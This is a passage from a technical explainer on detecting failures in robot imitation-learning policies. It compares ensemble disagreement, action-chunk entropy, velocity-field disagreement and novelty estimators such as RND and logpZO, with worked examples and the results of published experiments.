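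In a second test, Menda and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, as an engineer would have to do with a real robot. They repeated an experiment with six rounds of training 30 times and counted a failure whenever the pendulum entered a state from which the expert could not recover. The doubt rule had no failures. The discrepancy rule had some at both thresholds they tried, and the stricter threshold reduced failures but slowed learning. This comparison is less even than the first because the discrepancy rule let the learner act in a region many times larger than the doubt rule did, so some of its failures may reflect a looser threshold. The doubt rule still produced the better learner, although it gave the learner less freedom.

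### The running robot

HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot with 18 numbers in its observation and six in its action. The expert was a policy that had learned to run by trial and error, and the learner was an ensemble of five networks. Each of the seven training rounds added one run of up to 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule and five pairs of thresholds for the combination, and measured each setting 100 times.

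The experiment used two scores, both based on how far the robot ran. The solo score, from the learner running alone, shows how well it had learned. The shared score, from the learner and expert running together, shows how much the learner's actions disrupted the run. A more lenient threshold generally raises the solo score but lowers the shared score. For the same loss in the shared score, the doubt rule produced the better learner. Requiring both conditions always improved the shared score, but it improved the solo score over the doubt rule alone at only one of the five settings, and only slightly.

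HalfCheetah has no strict measure of safety. Menda and colleagues assumed that a high shared score meant the robot was avoiding what one might call failure states, but a robot can also lose distance by stumbling harmlessly or running more slowly. They attributed the doubt rule's success to their test problems satisfying their assumptions about risk. The experiments therefore show that the doubt rule works well where familiar states are mostly safe, but not how often that is the case.

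### A test with collisions

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) tested more directly whether disagreement predicts danger. A simulated car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. During training, a person watched the learner drive, took over when the car got into danger, and steered it back. The software recorded the ensemble's disagreement at each takeover, and Kelly and colleagues used the later recordings to set a threshold.

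They then started the trained policy from states below the threshold and from states above it. All starting states came from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds, so the cars in the second group were not already pointing straight off the road.

| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low disagreement | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
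| High disagreement | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent after a start with high disagreement, and road departures were 20 times as frequent. This is good evidence that disagreement can predict crashes, at least in a task where a careful driver has plenty of room to keep a safety margin. It doesn't show that Menda and colleagues' argument explains the result. Kelly and colleagues expected poor driving in high-disagreement states both because experts avoid risky places and because the policy has too little data in those states to drive well. The lack of data would lead to crashes even if those states were no more dangerous than others.

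### Tasks that bring the expert close to failure

In some tasks, the expert cannot keep a safe distance from failure. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, call a part of a task a bottleneck if only a precise sequence of actions gets through it. In their example, a coffee-making robot has to grasp a pod, insert it into the machine and close the lid, and each step is a bottleneck. If the pod is slightly off, it hits the rim of the slot. Every successful demonstration passes through these bottlenecks, so their states are among the most familiar in the data. Hoque and colleagues mention moving a fork close to someone's mouth, where a mistake could also hurt the person.

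A bottleneck can make familiar states more dangerous than unfamiliar ones. In the example with 1,000 states, suppose the demonstrations cover 90 of the 100 dangerous states instead of 5. Then 17% of familiar states are dangerous, compared with 2% of unfamiliar ones, so an alarm based on disagreement would go off mostly in safe states.

Disagreement can also be low in a bottleneck but still too high for the task. If the members' outputs differ by two millimetres, their variance is far smaller than in an unfamiliar scene, but two millimetres may be enough to miss the slot. Variance doesn't account for how much error the task allows.

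In their conclusion, Menda and colleagues describe "the conflation of safety and familiarity" as an assumption that future work should relax, and give bottlenecks as the reason. ThriftyDAgger later added a separate estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task.

Training on corrections may also weaken the assumption that disagreement signals danger. In the driving experiment, each takeover added examples of a car in danger and of how to recover. After several rounds, the data contains many states close to failure, so the policies should disagree less in those states. This is appropriate if the learner has learned to recover, but low disagreement then no longer means that the car is far from an obstacle.

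### Harmless surprises and confident mistakes

An unfamiliar scene is often harmless, even where experts keep a margin. For example, the fruit and pans on the table did no harm in many of the bowl arm's attempts. Keller and colleagues found that among the changes one of their unfamiliarity scores detected almost perfectly, some lowered the policy's success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others reduced it to zero.

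The opposite error occurs when an ensemble is confident but acts badly in a familiar place. Menda and colleagues note that the doubt rule can still lead to unsafe states because it doesn't limit how far the learner may depart from the expert once the ensemble's members agree. EnsembleDAgger also applies the discrepancy rule to guard against this, but that rule can't be used once the expert is gone. *EqC* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting failures during a run, lists slipping contacts, blocked camera views and accumulating control errors as common causes of failure in ordinary scenes. For instance, if a bowl is wet, every member may close the gripper in the same way, and the bowl slips out. Römer and colleagues also warn that some scenes may look simple but be hard for the policy because of complex contact between objects.

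Disagreement may also fail to rise in a situation that people would call new. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, trained five networks to predict whether a simulated robot's possible movements would make it collide with a pedestrian. They measured the spread of these predictions across networks and across random dropout within each network. The spread averaged 0.36 in normal conditions, 0.82 when they added noise to the pedestrian's measured position and speed, and 2.41 when they hid the position. It did not rise significantly when they replaced pedestrians who make way for the robot with ones who don't.

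Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations for the low spread. The networks may have generalised well enough that the new behaviour did not count as unfamiliar, since even cooperative pedestrians walk straight ahead while the robot is far away. Or dropout may have made the networks overconfident. The low spread would be correct in the first case but a dangerous miss in the second, and an engineer cannot tell which it is from the spread alone.

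### Why engineers use the signal anyway

Engineers can compute disagreement without recording any failures. To train their networks, Lütjens and colleagues needed runs that ended in collisions, which are acceptable in simulation but not with real pedestrians. Failures also vary too much for engineers to record every kind. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower. Training data will not include most of the ways the tower can fall.

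An ensemble of policies also needs no description of the hazard. Classical safety methods calculate which states lead to failure, but require equations for the robot's motion and a definition of failure. Such equations are hard to write for a stack of blocks seen through a camera, and harder still for a hazard nobody has thought of. The ensemble trains on demonstrations the engineer has already collected for the policy, and nobody has to label states as safe or dangerous.

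*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea without an ensemble. Starting from demonstrated states, the method picks actions that the demonstrators would have been unlikely to take, predicts where each would lead, and treats the resulting states as unsafe examples. A second network learns to separate these from the demonstrated states, and a filter uses this network to change the robot's actions. The method assumes only that the demonstrations are safe and that none passes through a state from which failure is unavoidable.

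Seo and colleagues measured how useful familiarity alone is for judging safety. Their simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They added filters that replaced a proposed action if it seemed unsafe, and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
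| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Trained with labelled failures, no disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained with labelled failures, plus disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter trained only on successful runs prevented about a third of the failures, roughly as many as the one that relied on labelled failures. The best filter used an ensemble to predict the next state, and avoided both known failures and actions whose outcomes the ensemble members disagreed on. It halved the failure rate, but most of its improvement over the filter trained on successes came from turning failures into unfinished attempts. For a robot near people or fragile objects, an unfinished attempt is often better than a failure.

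Finally, disagreement can be measured before the robot moves, by comparing the members' proposed actions before the arm receives its next command. A force sensor can detect a collision only once it has begun. The engineer then only has to choose a threshold for disagreement, which Römer and colleagues set for each of their real-world tasks using ten successful runs and no failed ones.

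## Measuring disagreement when several actions are correct

The variance score compares one action from each ensemble member, which works well if every scene has a single right action. Many scenes have several, since a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or right, or grip a bowl by the near or far side of its rim. A flow-matching policy can learn all the options in its demonstrations and pick one at random each time. Two such policies may pick different options in a scene that both have learned well, and an alarm based on variance would then stop a robot that was about to succeed.

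### Two identical policies with different actions

Suppose half of the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left, recorded as −1, and half passed it on the right, recorded as +1. Two policies trained on these demonstrations both learn to go left or right with equal probability. If we sample one action from each policy, the two actions match half the time and are 2 apart the other half. The average difference is therefore 1, even though the policies are identical and their true disagreement is zero.

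Comparing the policies' average actions gives the right result for these two policies, because both averages are 0, but it would miss their disagreement with a policy that always drives straight ahead into the obstacle, whose average is also 0. The entropy formula for epistemic uncertainty gives a sensible answer in each of these cases. The table gives entropy in bits, where one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss.

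| Policy A | Policy B | Average gap between sampled actions | Gap between average actions | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | Left or right | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always left | Always right | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Left or right | Always straight | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the first row, the two policies together and each policy alone have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is zero. In the last row, the pair goes straight half the time, left a quarter of the time and right a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The individual policies have entropies of 1 and 0 bits, an average of 0.5, which leaves 1 bit of disagreement. Neither of the two simple gaps distinguishes the first row from the last.

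This calculation needs the probability of every action, but a flow-matching policy outputs only actions. A SmolVLA chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each has 350 dimensions, far too many to estimate probabilities by counting a few dozen samples.

### Action-chunk entropy

Action-chunk entropy (ACE), which Römer and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the counting feasible by looking at one future moment at a time. The policy generates a batch of chunks for the same observation. For each of the $H$ time steps in the chunk, the software divides space into small cells and counts how many of the sampled gripper positions fall into each one. If $p_{i,c}$ is the share of samples in cell $c$ at step $i$, the score is

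$$\text{ACE} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_c p_{i,c}\,\log_2 p_{i,c}$$

If 16 of 32 actions sampled at a single time step fall into a cell at −1 and the other 16 into a cell at +1, their variance is 1 and their entropy is 1 bit. If the 32 samples spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, each 0.1 wide, their variance is only about 0.05 but their entropy is 3 bits. A policy with two clear routes therefore gets a lower ACE score than one that has not settled on any route. Römer and colleagues argue that the options in demonstrations are usually separate, such as picking up object A, B or C, so in a run that is going well each sampled action should clearly belong to one of them.

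The score depends on the cell size. The original method fixes this size in advance from the range of actions in successful runs. For their 2026 tests, Römer and colleagues set it to 3% of the range of the current samples, which worked better. With this change, doubling all distances between the samples does not change the score, so the score measures how clustered the samples are, not how widely they spread.

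ACE uses only one policy, so it cannot measure disagreement. It estimates the entropy of that policy's actions, which the formula for epistemic uncertainty subtracts, so Keller and colleagues class it as largely aleatoric. If demonstrators lifted a bowl along many slightly different paths, ACE will be high even in a familiar scene. Römer and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that varied or clumsy demonstrations can temporarily raise ACE even in successful runs.

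ACE can still help predict failures, because a policy's samples often scatter in scenes it has not learned. In the 2025 experiments, which covered three simulated and two real tasks with a separate policy for each, ACE reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.74, the highest of any single score tested. ACE values were also higher in failed runs under ordinary conditions than in successful runs with altered scenes, as a failure score's should be. However, for every score, the researchers chose the averaging period and threshold type that worked best across these same tasks, so 0.74 may be somewhat too high.

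### What a velocity field shows about the options

A flow-matching policy's velocity field contains information about all of its options, including those that a particular sample does not take. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, write the ideal field as

$$v(x,s) = \frac{m(x,s) - x}{1-s}$$

Here $x$ is the partly formed chunk at time $s$, and $m(x,s)$ is the average of all the finished chunks it could become, weighted by their probability. The velocity points from the current chunk to that average, and dividing by $1-s$ gives the speed at which the chunk would reach it in the remaining time.

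In the obstacle example, a partly formed action might be 0.2 halfway through generation, at $s = 0.5$. For a policy that goes left or right with equal chance, +1 is now more likely than −1 and the expected result is 0.38, so the velocity is (0.38 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.36, toward the right. For a policy that always goes straight, the velocity is (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4, back toward the middle. Two identical left-or-right policies have the same velocity at every point, so they produce different actions only when they start from different noise.

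Rao and colleagues plotted such fields for a small test model and for the VLA π0.5. When the next action was clear, the paths from noise to action were almost straight and ended close together. When several actions were valid, the field split into separate basins, and each path bent toward one of them. In π0.5 this happened mostly near contact, for example when the policy could either close the gripper on a mug or wait. ACE uses only the gripper's position, so it would detect this choice only through its effect on the arm's movement. For unfamiliar inputs, the fields became chaotic, and the paths curved sharply and ended far apart. The plots show a few examples projected onto two dimensions, so they illustrate the difference between these cases but do not measure how reliable that difference is.

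### From mutual information to velocity fields

In 2026 Römer and colleagues proposed velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which compares the velocity fields of several policies at the same partly formed chunks. They derived it from the entropy formula for epistemic uncertainty. That formula gives the mutual information between the action and the weights, which measures how much knowing the right weights would reveal about the action. The mutual information is zero if every plausible setting of the weights gives the same distribution of actions.

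The derivation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right]$$

It is zero if the distributions are the same, and infinite if $p$ produces actions that $q$ never does. Because $p(a \mid o, D)$ is the average of the distributions for the individual weight settings, the difference of entropies can be rewritten as

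$$\text{epistemic} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a \mid o,\theta)\,\|\,p(a \mid o,D)\big)\Big]$$

Epistemic uncertainty is thus the average divergence of a single policy from the combined prediction of all plausible ones.

An ensemble replaces all plausible policies with $M$ trained members, whose distributions are $p_1, \dots, p_M$. Their combined prediction is hard to work with, because it has no trained velocity field of its own. However, the KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from an average is at most the average of the divergences. This gives a bound that involves only pairs of members:

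$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_i\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_j p_j\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

The bound can be loose. If one policy goes left 80% of the time and the other goes left 20% of the time, the left-hand side of the inequality is 0.28 bits and the right-hand side is 0.60 bits. If one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, the left-hand side is 1 bit and the right-hand side is infinite.

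The remaining problem is the divergence between two flow-matching policies. Engineers could in principle calculate the probability of each sampled chunk, but Römer and colleagues rule this out as too expensive for outputs with many dimensions. They proved instead that the divergence depends only on the difference between the two velocity fields, $u^1$ and $u^2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_s\sim p^1_s}\big\lVert u^1(x_s,s) - u^2(x_s,s)\big\rVert^2\,ds$$

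Here $p^1_s$ is the distribution of the first policy's partly formed chunks at time $s$. The proof follows the divergence as noise turns into actions. At $s = 0$ both policies have the same pure noise, so the divergence is zero, and its final value is the sum of all its growth along the way. The rate of growth is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^1_s}\Big[(u^1-u^2)^\top\big(\nabla\log p^1_s - \nabla\log p^2_s\big)\Big]$$

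where each gradient $\nabla\log p_s$ points in the direction in which the probability of a partly formed chunk rises fastest. For the straight-line blending of noise and data that these policies train on, the velocity determines this gradient:

$$\nabla \log p_s(x) = \frac{s\,u(x,s) - x}{1-s}$$

Subtracting the gradients of the two policies cancels the $-x$ terms and leaves $\frac{s}{1-s}(u^1-u^2)$. Substituting this into the rate of growth gives the weighted squared difference in the theorem.

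The theorem holds for exact velocity fields, under mild smoothness conditions on the distributions. A trained network only approximates its field, and it has no training examples from unfamiliar scenes to make the approximation accurate there. VFD is therefore an estimate motivated by the theorem, and tests have to show whether it is useful.

### Computing the score in ten steps

With two members, the software draws random noise and lets the first member turn it into a chunk in ten steps. Before each step, it evaluates both members' velocities at the same partly formed chunk, squares the difference and multiplies it by the weight. It then repeats this along the second member's path, because the KL divergence from A to B can differ from the one from B to A. In general, with $N = 10$ steps at times $s_\ell = \ell/10$, the score is

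$$\text{VFD}(o) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\sum_{i\neq j}\,\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\big\lVert v_i(x^{(i)}_{s_\ell}) - v_j(x^{(i)}_{s_\ell})\big\rVert^2$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the path of member $i$, and a small batch of noise samples approximates the expectation. The formula leaves out pairs of a member with itself, which multiplies the bound by a constant and doesn't affect how scenes rank.

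The weight $s/(1-s)$ is 0 at the first step, 1 at the sixth and 9 at the tenth. The score stays finite because the last velocity is evaluated at $s = 0.9$, before the weight becomes infinite at $s = 1$. Late differences count more because little noise remains by then. Early on, the same partly formed chunk could become many different actions, so a difference in velocity is weaker evidence that the policies' final actions differ.

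Stopping at 0.9 can also make the score far lower than the true divergence. The table compares the exact KL divergence with the ten-step sum for two policies that each output a single normally distributed number, with means 1 apart, assuming that both velocity fields are exact.

| Standard deviation of each policy's action | Exact divergence | Ten-step sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 39 |
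| 0.01 | 5,000 | 103 |

If each policy always outputs one fixed action, the exact divergence is infinite, while the ten-step sum is about 104 times the squared distance between the two actions. So when each policy has only one option, VFD ranks scenes much as the variance score does. The two scores differ when the policies have several options, because VFD compares all their options rather than just the one each policy happened to pick.

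Römer and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with two valid answers for every input. They trained five small models on 4,000 inputs from a ring-shaped region. VFD was high for inputs far from the ring and closely resembled the models' actual divergence from the known correct distribution.

### Members that start from the same policy

Pretraining several large policies from scratch would be very expensive. Römer and colleagues instead took one pretrained base policy and fine-tuned several copies of it on the same demonstrations, shuffled differently for each copy. Most of their experiments used ensembles of two policies, which may both lack whatever the base policy failed to learn.

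Using more than two members from the same base barely changed how well VFD predicted success on simulated tasks. Römer and colleagues take this as evidence that the members do not collapse into one solution, but the members could still share blind spots. Independently pretrained policies would be a stronger test. In a separate experiment on detecting failures of a real arm, four members achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for two.

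Fine-tuning at least produces more useful differences between ensemble members than changing only the last layer of the network. Römer and colleagues also created second members with a Laplace approximation, which uses the training loss to estimate how far the weights could move and still fit the data, then draws new weights from that range. They applied it only to the last layer, and the resulting VFD scores predicted task success much worse than scores from two fine-tuned members.

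### Other scores for generative policies

In the simplest alternative, Action-L2, the ensemble members generate finished action chunks from independent noise, and the score is the average distance between the chunks. This has the same problem as the obstacle example, since two identical policies can choose different options and get a high score.

Generative uncertainty (GU) avoids this by giving every member the same starting noise. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* to find poor AI-generated images. Their method samples several versions of the network's last layer and generates an image with each from the same noise. It compares the images by content rather than pixel by pixel, fitting a single normal distribution and using its entropy as the score. Römer and colleagues' version for robots uses ensemble members instead of sampled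 last layers and compares action chunks directly. With the same noise, identical policies produce identical chunks. But if one policy goes left slightly more often than another, some noise samples near the boundary between left and right will send one left and the other right. GU will be high for those samples even though the policies are nearly the same. Römer and colleagues also object that a single normal distribution describes several separate options poorly.

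Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, proposed DECU, also for image generators. One member removes noise up to a branching point, and all members then predict the next step from the same partly finished image. With $D_{ij}$ as the squared distance between the predictions of members $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j e^{-D_{ij}}\Big)$$

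This score resembles VFD at a single moment, but it cannot exceed $\ln M$, which is 0.69 for two members. Berry and colleagues found that it approached this limit as the members' predictions moved apart. Römer and colleagues placed the branching point at $s = 0.995$, where dividing by $1-s$ makes even small differences between ideal fields very large. The score may therefore have been near its limit in many scenes, which would make those scenes hard to rank.

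Keeping the noise fixed also lets researchers test whether different weights or different noise give the better warning. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made four copies of π0.5, each with small random changes to its weights. They measured the variance of the chunks that the original and the four copies produced from the same noise, then the variance of five chunks that the original produced from different noise. In three groups of simulated tasks with moved objects, each with 500 runs, the AUROC for failure was 0.96, 0.64 and 0.89 with altered weights, and 0.94, 0.48 and 0.85 with different noise. The altered weights did better in every group, but two of the three differences were small, so the spread of a single policy's actions already contained much of the information about failure.

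### Predicting which tasks a policy can do

Römer and colleagues first tested whether VFD is higher on tasks that a policy tends to fail. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, the hardest part of the LIBERO benchmark, and three policies: two VLAs, SmolVLA and the larger X-VLA, and FastWAM, which predicts future video as well as actions. Each policy had trained on 30 other LIBERO tasks and three of the ten test tasks. It then received five randomly chosen demonstrations of the test tasks in each of 15 rounds.

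After each round, the researchers averaged each score over a task's opening scenes. They then ranked the ten tasks by average score and by success rate, and compared the two rankings. A value of 1 in the table means that success always fell as the score rose, and 0 means no relationship. The values are averages over all rounds and three repetitions of the experiment.

| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
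|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| GU | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Action-L2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| ACE | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |
| DECU | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

VFD did best on all three policies, and Keller and colleagues obtained a similar 0.75 when they repeated the SmolVLA test. Its lead over GU is less certain, because it was only 0.05 on X-VLA, and the 0.17 lead on FastWAM was no larger than the standard deviation of VFD's result between repetitions. Action-L2 and ACE even tended to be higher on tasks where FastWAM did well. Each ranking also contained only ten tasks, so a few tasks changing places could shift the correlation considerably.

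Another test kept the scenes the same and changed only the instructions. In the most heavily altered of five versions, "put both moka pots on the stove" became "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". Success fell as VFD rose, and this trend was clearer than for the other scores. Disagreement between ensemble members therefore reflects unfamiliar wording as well as unfamiliar images.

Römer and colleagues list two limitations. These tests assess a whole task from its first observation, which may not reveal difficult contact later on. SAVE, their procedure for using VFD to decide which demonstrations to collect, doesn't account for how much a demonstration of one task would help with another.

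### Detecting failures during a run

Römer and colleagues then computed VFD each time the policy generated a new chunk, and raised an alarm if it passed a threshold set from successful runs. To save time, they followed only the path of the policy that controlled the robot and compared velocities at up to four moments instead of ten. There were three tests:

- In Push-T, the simulated task with the T-shaped block, conditions matched those in training, but the policy failed 80% of its 200 runs.
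- In LIBERO-Plus, SmolVLA failed about half of its 1,800 runs on altered tasks.
- The test on the real arm used the 152 runs with unfamiliar objects on the table. Besides putting a bowl on a plate, the arm had to stack bowls and place a Lego brick in a drawer.

The baselines included ACE and two novelty estimators, logpZO and RND-OE, which score only the policy's internal representation of the scene. The first two numeric columns show VFD's true positive and true negative rates, and the rest show balanced accuracy.

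| Test | VFD: failures caught | VFD: successes without alarm | VFD | ACE | logpZO | RND-OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 38% | 89% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 92% | 66% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Real arm | 60% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 72% over the three tests, 8 percentage points above that of logpZO, the next best method. Most of this difference came from VFD raising fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND-OE. The novelty estimators often raised alarms at changes that the policy could handle.

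Some of the comparisons behind the average were close. On LIBERO-Plus, VFD was only 4 points ahead of ACE, and ACE was slightly better when the camera had moved (0.73 compared with 0.72). On the real arm, VFD was 3 points ahead of logpZO but caught far fewer failures, 60% compared with 90%. In the drawer task, VFD caught only 30%, and logpZO had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.71 compared with 0.60. VFD also missed most of the failures in familiar Push-T scenes, perhaps because both ensemble members had learned the same mistakes.

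VFD's alarms on the real arm also came later than logpZO's. On average, VFD detected failures after about half the length of the task's longest run, compared with 14% for logpZO. Römer and colleagues also calculated a version of balanced accuracy that gives less credit for late alarms. On the real arm, logpZO scored 0.64 on this measure and VFD scored 0.58. An engineer may prefer logpZO, despite its extra false alarms, if a late alarm means a broken bowl or an injured hand.

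## Novelty estimators and how they score a scene

A novelty estimator needs only one policy. Engineers choose a representation of the scene, fit a model to examples from familiar scenes, and use the model to score each new observation. The representation can be the raw camera image or an embedding, the list of numbers that the policy's network uses internally to represent the observation.

### Reconstruction error

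An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input $x$ to a few numbers with an encoder $e$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $d$. The novelty score is the squared difference between input and reconstruction:

$$\lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert^2$$

Training minimises the network's reconstruction error on familiar inputs. The middle layer holds only a few numbers, which can encode only patterns that recur in the training data, so the network should reconstruct an unfamiliar input badly.

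In the plate-and-mat example, the plate always stood on the mat during the demonstrations. An autoencoder can compress the two positions to their average and rebuild both as that average, without error on any demonstration. If the plate is at 0.9 and the mat at 0.5, the autoencoder rebuilds both as 0.7, and the score is 0.08. But if both are at 2.0, far outside the demonstrated range, it rebuilds them perfectly, so the score is zero. A deep autoencoder can also rebuild some strange images well, especially simple ones such as a blank wall.

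Robotics researchers were using reconstruction error by the early 1990s, when Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a vehicle from camera images and to reconstruct each image. A poor reconstruction suggested that the vehicle was on a kind of road the network had not been trained for. Richter and Roy (2017) used an autoencoder on a fast-moving robot car. When the autoencoder reconstructed an image poorly, the robot stopped relying on its learned collision predictions and used a more cautious rule.

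*Error-Aware Imitation Learning from Teleoperation Data for Mobile Manipulation* (Wong, Tung and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated robot that drove around a kitchen and moved a bowl with its arm. An autoencoder predicted a future state from the current one, and it could represent several possible futures because people reach the same goal in different ways. Across five tasks, it detected more than 85% of the errors, and more than 85% of its alarms were correct.

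A scene can also look familiar when its physics has changed. If the floor becomes more slippery, for example, every position of the robot may be familiar while the change from one position to the next is not. To detect such changes, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, trained autoencoders to rebuild each state given the state before it. In tests with policies that had learned by trial and error, this improved detection by up to 17% over earlier methods.

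### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes a method in which one network learns to imitate another. Random network distillation (RND) was first used to reward simulated agents for visiting new states. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $f_\theta$ trains to match the target's outputs on familiar data, and the score is the remaining gap:

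$$\lVert f_\theta(x) - g(x) \rVert$$

The target's outputs are useful, though unrelated to the robot's task, because the predictor can learn them only from the examples it receives. The predictor should therefore match them well near those examples and poorly elsewhere.

Suppose the target multiplies the plate's position by 0.8 and the mat's by 0.3, and the predictor starts with weights of 0.1 and 0.4. Plate and mat are always together in the data, so the predictor matches the target there once its weights add up to 1.1. As with the policies in the earlier example, each training step changes both weights equally, and they end at 0.4 and 0.7.

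| Plate | Mat | Target output | Predictor output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |

RND detects the plate off the mat but misses the last scene, as the autoencoder did. Real target networks are nonlinear, so they are harder for a predictor to match that far from the data. Weight decay harms RND less than it harms a plain ensemble. It made the policies in the earlier example agree everywhere, but here it would bring the predictor's weights to 0.55 each and leave the target unchanged, and the score with the plate off the mat would still be 0.10.

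RND is closely related to the ensembles of Osband and colleagues, in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. If every member is trained to output zero, its trainable part has to cancel its random part, which is the predictor's task in RND with the sign reversed. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* therefore treats each output number of the two networks as one ensemble member, so the average squared gap between their outputs estimates the variance of the ensemble's predictions. But this ensemble predicts a constant zero, not the robot's actions, so the score does not measure whether the policy can choose a suitable action.

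Ciosek and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation by Fitting Prior Networks*, gave theoretical reasons to expect that scores of this kind do not underestimate the uncertainty of a comparable Bayesian model. They also reported that such scores detected unfamiliar images better than deep ensembles did. Their tests used image classifiers, not robot policies. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) continues this line of theory.

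### RND on a policy's embeddings

RND-OE, a version that Römer and colleagues built in 2025, gives both networks the policy's embedding of the observation instead of the camera image. They expected unfamiliar embeddings to be a better sign of failure than unfamiliar images, because the policy generates its actions from the embedding. The policy's image encoder has already learned to extract useful features, so the predictor needs little data. Römer and colleagues trained it on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

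The predictor has six layers and the target has four. A predictor that is too small could not match the target even on familiar data, so the score would be high for every scene.

Because RND-OE is trained on the policy's successful rollouts, its score measures how much a scene differs from the scenes in those rollouts rather than from the demonstrations. If none of the ten rollouts had the bowl on the left side of the table, RND-OE might give a scene with the bowl there a high score, even though many demonstrations covered it.

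An observation may also not show what is unusual about a scene. In a real-world task where a robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel, Römer and colleagues sometimes turned the rope around its own axis beforehand. This changed how the rope bent, but the first images did not show it. The difference became visible only after the robot had put one end down and the rope moved back toward its original shape, so a score based on the images could not rise until then.

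### Clusters and probability densities

A simpler estimator stores typical embeddings and measures the distance to the nearest one. Römer and colleagues adapted such a method from earlier work as a baseline. The method applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the training embeddings vary most, and then groups the shortened embeddings into 64 clusters. The score for a new scene is the distance from its embedding to the nearest cluster centre.

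Discarding directions can hide the change that makes a scene unfamiliar. In the plate-and-mat example, PCA would keep the average of the two positions and discard their difference, which was always zero. A plate at 0.9 with the mat at 0.5 would then look the same as both at 0.7.

logpZO, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), estimates how probable an embedding is under the training data. It uses flow matching, the method by which many policies turn noise into actions, but trains a separate network to turn noise into embeddings. For a new observation, the software runs this network backward from the embedding to the noise $z$ that would have produced it. The score is $\lVert z \rVert^2$. Familiar embeddings should lead back to ordinary noise, and unfamiliar ones to noise values so large that they would rarely occur.

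Suppose an embedding is a single number, and its values in familiar scenes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The flow multiplies noise by 0.1, and running it backward divides the embedding by 0.1. An embedding of 0.1 gives a noise value of 1 and a score of 1, while an embedding of 0.3 gives a noise value of 3 and a score of 9.

The score can miss an unfamiliar scene when familiar scenes form separate groups. Suppose half of the training embeddings lie close to −1, the other half lie close to +1, and a new scene has an embedding of 0. By symmetry, the velocity at 0 is zero at every step, so the backward path stays there and the score is 0, the lowest possible. The full formula for the embedding's probability also includes how strongly the flow stretches the space at that point. The stretching is strong in the gap between the groups, but logpZO leaves this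 term out. This exact case is unlikely with real embeddings, which have dozens or hundreds of dimensions, but it shows that a low score doesn't prove that the training data included similar scenes.

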